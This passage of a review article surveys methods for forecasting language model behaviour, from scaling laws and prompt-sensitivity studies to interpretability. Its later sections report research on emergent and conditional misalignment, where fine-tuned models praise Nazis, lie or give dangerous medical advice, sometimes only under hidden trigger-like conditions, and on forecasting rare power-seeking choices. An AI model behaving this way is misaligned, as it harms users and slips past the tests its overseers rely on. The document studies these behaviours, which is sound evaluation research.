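Each family has its own intercept a, which measures its efficiency, but all families share the slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃. Suppose a developer has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a new recipe and wants to know how a 70-billion-parameter version would do. The developer takes the slopes from other developers' models, uses the small model's scores to set the intercept, and puts the larger N and D into the formula. For each test, an S-shaped curve then converts the skills to a score, starting from the score expected by guessing.

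Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. They gave Sloth data on only the smallest model in a family and used it to predict the larger models' scores. It was often more accurate than the alternatives, which included formulas based only on total compute. In the version with three skills, the one they named "reasoning" appeared to depend mainly on model size, and "knowledge" appeared to depend heavily on both size and data. Training models to follow instructions greatly improved the "instruction following" skill in every family they examined.

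The intercept captures everything a developer does differently, from cleaner data to better post-training. Sloth can therefore measure how efficient a recipe is, but it doesn't show why. For this reason, it puts a base model and its instruction-tuned version in separate families. A developer that changes its recipe will usually have to train at least one small model with the new recipe before Sloth can forecast a large one.

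### Fitting old models and testing new ones

Recipes also improve across the whole field, so a law fitted to last year's models can be out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the best score that developers could reliably reach with a given amount of training compute, including the effects of post-training. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-curve, which they call a capability boundary, to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute.

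They divided thousands of models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last running from January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. If nothing had changed, about 98% of the newer models should have scored below the boundary. On four of the tests (BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, which cover reasoning puzzles, science and general knowledge), the share was within 2 percentage points of that. A boundary that was far too high would also pass this check, because 100% of the models would score below it. However, a second measure, which also accounts for how far scores are from the boundary, remained stable on these tests too.

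The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where more of the newer models than expected scored above the old boundary. It moved less on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Base models scored well below the boundary on both tests but close to it on MMLU-Pro. So the forecasts were least stable on the tests where post-training makes a large difference, as one would expect if better post-training had raised the boundary.

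The same study separately estimates the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters. From the start of the data to the end, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, also a large change for a supposedly stable test. One likely reason is that later models of the same size were trained on more text, and therefore with more compute.

Knowing a model's compute improved the predictions only moderately. Zhang and colleagues also tried a flat boundary that ignored compute. Its prediction of the share of models that would fall below it in the following period was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. They compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so these figures test how well the boundary holds over time, not how well it extrapolates to larger models. When they evaluated another 2,400 models, released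 between April 2024 and March 2026, the old boundaries still lay above the best results on most tests. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, mostly among models with the most compute.

A regulator could use such a boundary as a rough upper limit on what a model can do. But a better training recipe could raise the true limit without any increase in compute, and the forecast would then be too low.

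### From averages to single questions

These methods forecast averages too. To forecast single questions, researchers can use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives every question a difficulty and every test-taker an ability. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If an easy question has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 2, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering the easy question correctly and a 27% chance on the hard one. A successor with ability 2 would have chances of 88% and 50%, and would average 69% on a test with equal numbers of each kind. Using the separate probabilities instead of 69% for every question would improve a forecaster's Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.18, but the forecaster still couldn't predict which hard questions the successor would get right.

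Maia Polo and colleagues combined this idea with Sloth. For each question in a set of maths problems, they used seven models' results to fit a formula that converts a model's skills into its chance of answering correctly. They then estimated the skills of three larger models and calculated each one's chance on every question. They used these chances to forecast how often a model would succeed at least once in several attempts. For example, a 20% chance on one attempt becomes 89% over ten. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers checked them as averages over all the questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts performance on any particular question.

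Sheng and Lu looked at individual questions, particularly "negative flips", which the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, each of the five new versions failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved (between 10 and 17 problems), although average accuracy across the study's tests had improved. Sheng and Lu had each model always pick its most likely next token, so these losses did not come from random variation in the answers.

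Item response theory implies that flips are concentrated among the harder questions. In the example above, the successor would fail 12% of the easy questions that the old model got right, and 50% of the hard ones. Sheng and Lu tested a similar idea, using the old model's confidence as a proxy for how difficult each question was for that model. They calculated the probability that the old model's confidence was lower on a randomly chosen flipped question than on a randomly chosen question that both versions got right. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

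| Test | Range over the five updates |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.44 to 0.64 |

The old model's confidence predicted well on MMLU-Pro but was close to useless for some updates on code, although the code figures are uncertain because HumanEval had few flips. Sheng and Lu suggest that the results differ because a multiple-choice answer is a single choice, whereas one mistake anywhere in a program can make it fail. The new model's confidence predicted somewhat better on MMLU-Pro (0.82 to 0.85), but getting it requires running the new model on the question.

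Results on questions that no model has tried are even harder to predict. A forecaster usually estimates a question's difficulty from earlier models' answers, but a hidden test may consist entirely of new questions. The forecaster then has to judge difficulty from the wording or from similar questions with known results.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model can make this kind of judgement too, since it can read a description of a test and has read about many earlier results in its training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability, which was whether a language model could tell, without running them, which of two machine learning programs would score higher. AI agents that do machine learning write such a program, run it, look at the score and try again, and one run can take up to nine hours.

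They collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks in areas such as image and text classification, and formed 18,438 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model that reasons before it answers, picked the better program 61.5% of the time. GPT-5.1 managed 58.8%. The researchers also varied what DeepSeek could read:

| Basis for the forecast | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Rule: the more complex program wins | 50.8% |
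| Task description and code | 56.7% |
| The same, with information about unrelated data | 56.8% |
| The same, with statistics on the right data | 59.0% |
| The same, with a written report on the right data | 61.3% |

GPT-5.1 wrote a script to analyse the data, a human expert checked its output, and GPT-5.1 then explained the results in a written report. One report included a warning that only 8.5% of the cases were positive, which would make plain accuracy misleading. Information about unrelated data barely helped, so the improvement came from the report's content rather than the longer prompt.

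Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model reasons about how well a program suits its data. The report's effect supports this, as does the drop to 55.9% when DeepSeek answered without reasoning first. But the complexity rule is a weak baseline. Some kinds of algorithm usually beat others, and a forecaster could do better than chance just by having learned from its training data which ones do. That knowledge may account for part of DeepSeek's 56.7% from the description and code. The study also concerns programs for narrow tasks, so its figures can't be applied to forecasts of a chatbot's scores or behaviour.

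The advantage over guessing was also small. A forecaster who is right 61.5% of the time and always states that confidence gets a Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. When DeepSeek ranked a whole list of programs, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time.

Such weak forecasts can still be useful when they take seconds and a run takes hours. DeepSeek was right more often when it was more confident, so an agent can use its confidence to decide when to rely on it. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that used the forecasts to discard unpromising programs and ran only the rest. It reached its results six times faster than an agent that ran everything, and its final performance was 6% better.

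## Base rates of behaviour and the effect of prompt wording

Once a model is finished, a developer can forecast a behaviour from how often that model has shown it before (its base rate), instead of using evidence from other models. The calculation is easy, and the main difficulty is judging whether the model's behaviour on old prompts is a good guide to its behaviour on new ones.

### Turning a count into a forecast

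Suppose a model gave dangerous medical advice in 3 of 100 test conversations. The obvious forecast for the next conversation is 3%. But the same reasoning would turn a count of zero into a forecast of 0%, and under the log score the penalty for a 0% forecast is infinite if the behaviour then occurs. Statisticians avoid this by starting from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate seemed before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s occurrences in n trials, it leads to this forecast:

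forecast = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

If the behaviour occurs in 3 of 100 trials, the forecast is 4/102, or about 3.9%. The formula works as if the developer had seen one extra trial with the behaviour and one without it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

A developer who knows more can use a more informative prior. If the previous version of the model gave dangerous advice 1% of the time, the developer might treat that as 200 earlier trials with 2 occurrences. Adding the 3 occurrences in 100 new trials gives 5/300, or 1.7%. The developer has to judge how similar the two versions are to decide how many trials the old record should count as.

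If the behaviour never occurs in 300 trials, the uniform prior gives a forecast of 1/302, or 0.3%. But a model with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of never showing the behaviour in 300 trials (0.99 to the power 300), so rates up to about 1% are still plausible. At a 1% rate, the behaviour would occur 10,000 times per million conversations. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so a developer would need about three million trials without the behaviour to lower the limit to one in a million.

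These figures assume that each trial is an independent draw from the same source as the future prompts. Three hundred different prompts come closer to meeting this assumption than three prompts with 100 answers each. The repeated answers would give a precise estimate of how the model responds to those three prompts, but little information about how it responds to others.

### Choosing the reference class

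A reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster counts. A single class for all prompts is often too broad. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with burglary and 15% of questions about medicine doses, and a hidden test contains equal numbers of each. A forecaster who predicts the overall rate of 55% for every prompt gets a Brier score of 0.2475, hardly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Using each category's own rate lowers the score to 0.0875.

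The improvement of 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the gap between each category's rate and the overall rate. In general, the improvement equals the average squared gap, so categories help a lot when their rates are far apart and not at all when they are the same. A forecaster who claims to understand a model should therefore be compared with the category rates rather than the overall rate.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in models whose behaviour got worse after further training. The overall rate captured the broad size of the problem reasonably well. But models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour.

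Categories can also be too narrow to give a reliable rate. The error in estimating a category's rate r from n past cases adds r(1 − r)/n to the expected Brier score. This raises the expected score by 1% with 100 past cases, but by 50% with only two. A sensible compromise is to start each category at the overall rate and give its own cases more weight as they accumulate. For example, if a new category has only two requests and the model refused both, the forecaster could add ten imaginary requests with the overall refusal rate of 55%. The forecast would be 7.5/12, or 62.5%, instead of 100%.

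The forecaster also has to know exactly how answers will be judged and counted, because a different judge or threshold would change the rate. In one experiment in *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, researchers trained a model on examples of aesthetic preferences and collected 150 answers to each of eight questions. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning roughly how well it fits human values. The researchers excluded answers that scored 50 or less for coherence, which left 918, and classed the 54 of those that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. Those 54 answers are 5.9% of the 918, but only 4.5% of all 1,200 collected.

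### Allowing for a change of wording

A hidden test may contain a familiar task in unfamiliar wording. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. To estimate it, a forecaster can write, say, ten versions of the instructions for a known test, run the model on each, and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. They can then use that figure as a prior for how much the wording of the hidden test will shift its score.

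Suppose the model averages 70% across the ten versions, and the hidden test has 100 questions of the same difficulty. Chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the forecaster would expect a score between about 61% and 79%. If wording adds a standard deviation of 3 points, the two combine to 5.5 (the square root of 4.6² + 3²), and the range widens to between 59% and 81%. If wording adds 10 points instead, the range is 48% to 92%.

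For a single yes-or-no item, the forecaster adjusts the probability, since there is no range to widen. If the model refused a prompt 20 times out of 20, the counting formula gives a 21/22, or 95%, chance that it will refuse the same prompt again. But if the model refuses only 85% of reworded versions of other prompts it had always refused, then 85% is the better forecast for a reworded version of this one.

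### How much wording matters

Early measurements suggested that forecasters should allow for very large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts, such as the spacing, capitals and punctuation around labels like "Passage" and "Answer". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks in which the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Models remained sensitive to format even when they were larger, had worked examples in the prompt, or had been trained to follow instructions.

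In the same experiments, a format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When Sclar and colleagues switched formats, the ranking of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 reversed about 14% of the time, with a gap of at least 2 points under each format. A developer could therefore learn from older models that format matters, but probably not which formats a new model will do badly with.

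A later paper, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of this variation to the scoring. Hua and colleagues tested seven newer models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often ignore the model's written answer and take whichever option the model gives the highest probability. Hua and colleagues compared this method with having another language model read the written answer and judge whether it was correct. When they used option probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a language model judged the written answers.

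Sclar and colleagues based their main results on option probabilities, so their figures may partly reflect the same problem. They also tested older models, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference comes from scoring. But a language-model judge isn't essential for stable results. On MATH, Hua and colleagues' conventional scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same answer, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

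Average scores can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions, using one model per benchmark. The verdict stayed the same across all 12 versions for 73% of the questions overall, 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Random sampling does not explain the changes, because the models always picked their most likely next token. The effect of wording is large for someone forecasting single items, since at least one version of the instructions changed the verdict on more than a quarter of the questions, though Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that wording has little effect.

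A forecaster should therefore allow for much less variation in an average score than in a single answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviations with the language-model judge were between 0.5 and 2 points for all seven models. Applying such small figures to refusals or misbehaviour would be risky, because none of the six benchmarks measured them. If the hidden test uses a rigid scoring program, the forecaster has to predict scoring errors as well as the model's answers.

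Forecasters also can't tell which wording will fail just from knowing how much scores vary. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task of predicting which versions will work, given a prompt and slight variations of it. This is probably hard. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that even strong models did much worse on the least favourable version of a request, and that it was often impossible to predict which version that would be.

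### Predicting the next token by counting words

Turner wanted developers to predict the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The low-compute predictor for that task is an n-gram rule, which looks up the last few tokens of the prompt in the model's training text and counts what came next. If "loved to" appears 100 times and "play" follows it 40 times, the rule gives "play" a probability of 40%.

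Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how well such rules match a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Some of his rules ignored certain tokens or allowed any token in a given position, so "the tired dog" and "the brown dog" could count as the same phrase. The 378 rules used up to seven tokens of context. He trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on 100 stories it had not seen. For each token, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time. On Wikipedia text, the figure was 68%.

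A forecaster couldn't achieve these figures, because nobody can pick the closest rule without first seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen himself says that his rules describe the model's predictions without explaining them, since he cannot tell in advance which rule will apply. He also tested a method that needs no such choice. It searches the training text for the last seven tokens and, if that exact sequence never occurs, tries the last six, then five, and so on. This method matched the model's top prediction on TinyStories 56.7% of the time. Adding context soon stopped helping much:

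| Maximum tokens of context | Fixed method | Closest of all the rules, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 78.0% |

(The last figure is 78% instead of 79% because Nguyen used a slightly different measure of closeness for this comparison.)

Nguyen trained the same model five times with the data in different orders, and the rules tended to fit well where the five versions agreed. A forecaster could use this agreement to decide how confident to be, but would have to train the model several times to measure it.

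Matching the top token more than half the time is impressive for simple counting, although Turner's test also required matching the probabilities. The stories were very simple, and the model was tiny by current standards. Nguyen points out that n-gram rules would do poorly on a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Even in his small model, as training went on, predictions moved away from the rules that used four or fewer tokens of context.

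### Predicting an answer from other answers

A model's answers to different questions about the same case should be consistent. If its answers rate a player in a game as probably lying, it should also tend to vote that player out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses this expected consistency to predict a model's decisions from its other answers, without looking at its internals.

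Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's details and judged whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles and one is the werewolf, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The researchers asked each model 16 questions about every case, of which three were about how likely it thought the event was and 13 called for a decision.

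Their method assumes that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and a and b are constants for each question. After fitting the constants on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

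So far, the method had already seen examples of every type of question. Smolin and Wilder then tested it on types of decision it had not seen. They had written many of the decisions in three equivalent ways. One told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold, such as one third. Another said that missing a true case was twice as costly as a false alarm. The last offered a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. In all three, a model that follows the instructions should act when it thinks the event is more than one-third likely. This allowed Smolin and Wilder to use a single formula for all of them:

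logit P(act) = α + β · (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. With illustrative values of α = 0, β = 3 and τ = 1/3, a model with a belief of 60% would act with a probability of 96%, and one with a belief of 20% would act with a probability of 11%.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed both framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in every case. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the formula had been fitted to examples of the same kind. Those models were also less consistent between framings, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet.

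A formula with two constants generalised to new domains and new framings together, which is more than can be expected of most predictors that take so little effort. Chan wanted varied hidden tests so that developers would need some insight into generalisation, but the formula worked because capable models were consistent, and it doesn't describe the computation that makes them so.

The method needs the model's answers to other questions about the same case. One may be enough, since for the best models a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But a developer who is not allowed to run the model on the hidden cases would have no such answer unless the regulator supplied it. The method also covers only one-off decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact. A model's belief can also change as it reasons. In a separate test of two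 models, about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a typical case came from differences in the reasoning the model generated, so answers from one run were a less reliable guide to another run.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

When a behaviour is too rare to appear in a test, developers can't estimate its rate by counting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a question about making chlorine gas almost every time, yet have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Researchers can estimate this chance by sampling many answers. If they only care about one exact answer, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

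The forecast depends on how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

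The real method plots the ten riskiest queries in the sample on scales that turn this pattern into a straight line, then fits the line and extends it to the size of the deployment. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled queries, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors are less serious than they sound. The new method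 was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and it underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The method also did well at forecasting how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, under different system prompts. Its average error in forecasting the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller on questions where no system prompt in the sample had pushed the probability above 50%, which is where a developer would need it most. On those questions, the average error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

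Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from samples of 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

These forecasts all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The fit also depends on only ten points, so an unusual sample can distort it. The simulated deployments were far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives, although the researchers expect the fitted line to hold at larger scales. Sampling enough answers to measure small probabilities takes a lot of compute, which is one reason others have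 tried to estimate rare outputs from a model's internals.

### Conditions missing from the sample

Counting can't reveal a behaviour that depends on a condition missing from every case in the sample. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025, which they named emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the original experiment trained GPT-4o to respond to coding requests with insecure code. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. A forecaster relying on GPT-4o's behaviour before this training would have had no reason to expect any of this.

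Experts did not expect it either. Before publishing, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes a summary by team member Owain Evans, who said the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that Evans cited the survey in reply to people who claimed online that the result was obvious.

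Hiding the real results among invented ones was a good precaution, because people who know a result easily convince themselves that they expected it. But the survey was modest. Evans calls it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and adds that he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. The respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The survey is reasonable evidence that the result was unexpected, but it can't show how far off the experts' forecasts would have been.

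A developer who first tried training a small model on the insecure code could easily have concluded that the training was safe. Evans says in the same interview that weaker models showed much less emergent misalignment after this training. He suggests that they may not have understood why the code was harmful.

The condition missing from a test can also be a detail of the prompt's wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked it eight general questions, sampled 100 answers to each, and found no misaligned answers. By the rule of thumb above, the upper limit on the misalignment rate for these questions is about 0.4%. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, more than 20 times that limit. Sampling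 more answers to the original questions would not have revealed the problem.

Extrapolating from the riskiest queries would also have missed it, unless some of them mentioned fish or the sea. A sample of real conversations would probably include a few that did. But if one conversation in 1,000 was about fishing, and 8.7% of those produced a bad answer, a developer would have to test about 11,500 conversations to expect one.

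Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with insecure code. They mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, and even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. They then added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the coding examples. With that prompt, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

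With the Python system prompt, the overall rate of misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but this trend did not hold for every question. When the researchers asked the model what it would wish for, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so extending the overall trend would have given a wrong prediction for that question.

Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can include it in their forecasts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model rate training data on known causes of the effect, such as whether the data teaches the assistant a consistently bad character. Like forecasts from base rates, this method depends on earlier cases resembling the new one. The aesthetic preferences in *Position* contained nothing malicious, yet the misalignment rate of 5.9% was comparable to rates other researchers had found after training on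 deliberately harmful data. A forecaster whose reference class included only harmful datasets would not have predicted this result.

A model's answers before narrow training provide a little information about which questions the training will affect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared alignment scores on the same questions before and after narrow training. They found some signs of a positive correlation, but the average scores had usually changed significantly. They predicted the later scores more successfully from the model's internal activity on those questions before training.

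## Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' result suggests that a model's internal activity contains information that its earlier answers do not. To measure how much this information helps a forecaster, researchers have to predict the same items from the model's internals and from a scaling law or behavioural base rate, then compare the scores.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, usually test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations should also predict failures that existing tests miss. In one of its examples, a model's handling of gender could depend on people's professions or on gender directly. Repeating the analysis supports both explanations,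 so researchers can tell which is right only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

### Finding the variables a model uses

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internals to predict whether its answers were correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

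One of their tasks, PriceTag, is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had suggested that models solve it by checking the price against each bound separately and answering yes if it passes both checks. The results of the two checks are the "causal variables", because the answer depends on them.

The next step is to find where the model stores these results. For every token in a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose the model correctly answers yes to one prompt and no to another, where the price is below the lower bound. Huang and colleagues run both prompts, copy part of the activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the copied part holds the result of the lower-bound check, the answer should change from yes to no. Using 10,000 pairs of prompts, a program adjusts which part to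 copy until the answers match the proposed algorithm as often as possible. For PriceTag, they found the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model has answered a new prompt correctly. They copy the variable from the model's run on that prompt into its runs on several prompts it is known to answer correctly, then measure how often the resulting answers are the ones the algorithm implies. If the model carried out the check on the new prompt, the result should work in the other runs too. If the copied result produces inconsistent answers, the model probably didn't use its normal method, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong.

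The low-compute predictor in the comparison was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Huang and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones from the model's activations.

### Familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Besides PriceTag, the model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence (IOI), name the country a city is in (RAVEL), answer MMLU questions, and obey an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter (UnlearnHP). They fitted every method on familiar prompts, then tested it on prompts with changes that should not affect the answer, such as a different currency sign. The scores below measure how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, on the same scale as Sheng and Lu's, where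 guessing scores 0.5. For methods with several variants, the table gives the best reported score.

| Task and change | Confidence, familiar prompts | Simulation, familiar prompts | Confidence, changed prompts | Simulation, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.94 | >0.99 | 0.77 | >0.99 |
| RAVEL, examples from Suriname | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
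| MMLU, added misleading option | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes tested, two for each task. Confidence still did well on some changes, scoring 0.93 when the Harry Potter passages were longer and 0.91 when the labels in the RAVEL prompts were in Chinese characters.

Simulation had the largest advantage where the change lowered the model's accuracy most. RAVEL prompts begin with examples of cities and their countries. When all the examples came from Vietnam, accuracy was 89%, close to the usual 90%, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93, so a forecaster would have gained nothing from the internals. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence dropped to 0.74, while the score for simulation stayed at 0.93.

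Access to activations alone was not enough to get this result. A probe on the last token of PriceTag prompts scored 0.96 on familiar prompts but 0.63 after the currency changed. Even a probe placed where the model stores the causal variables fell from 0.96 to 0.69. These probes had learned patterns that correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts, whereas the simulation tested whether the model was still using the same method.

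The simulation needs a good account of that method. For MMLU, whose questions range from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues only had an account of how models choose among lettered options, and on familiar questions simulation did no better than confidence. UnlearnHP is the closest of the five tasks to forecasting refusals. The simulation had a large advantage on that task, but it almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues reworded the request (0.77 against 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for the simulation).

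The comparison also left out some predictors that need little compute. The test sets were built with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the overall base rate could do no better than chance. Nobody tried to predict errors from the text of the prompt, for example from how close a price was to one of the bounds. The simulation also took more compute than measuring confidence, because it reran the model for every prompt that received a copied variable, so Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

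A more basic problem for a prediction evaluation is that all these methods require running the model on the test prompt, which a developer could not do under Chan's procedure. The methods are better suited to checking a model's answers while people are using it.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to meeting Chan's conditions. They looked only at how models processed familiar inputs, then predicted how the same models would treat a new kind of input.

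Researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. A model could get every training example right by following either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from left to right. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, and "(()" satisfies neither. The training data contained only strings like these, on which the rules agree. The string ")(" satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule, so a model's answers on such strings show which rule it has learned.

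The models had one to three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. They also differed in their random starting points, the order of their training data and their weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. All labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they labelled the new kind differently. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 used a cruder rule that classified each string by its first symbol.

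To predict the rule, Li and colleagues examined the models' attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. They looked for heads whose weights separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, about a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no such head.

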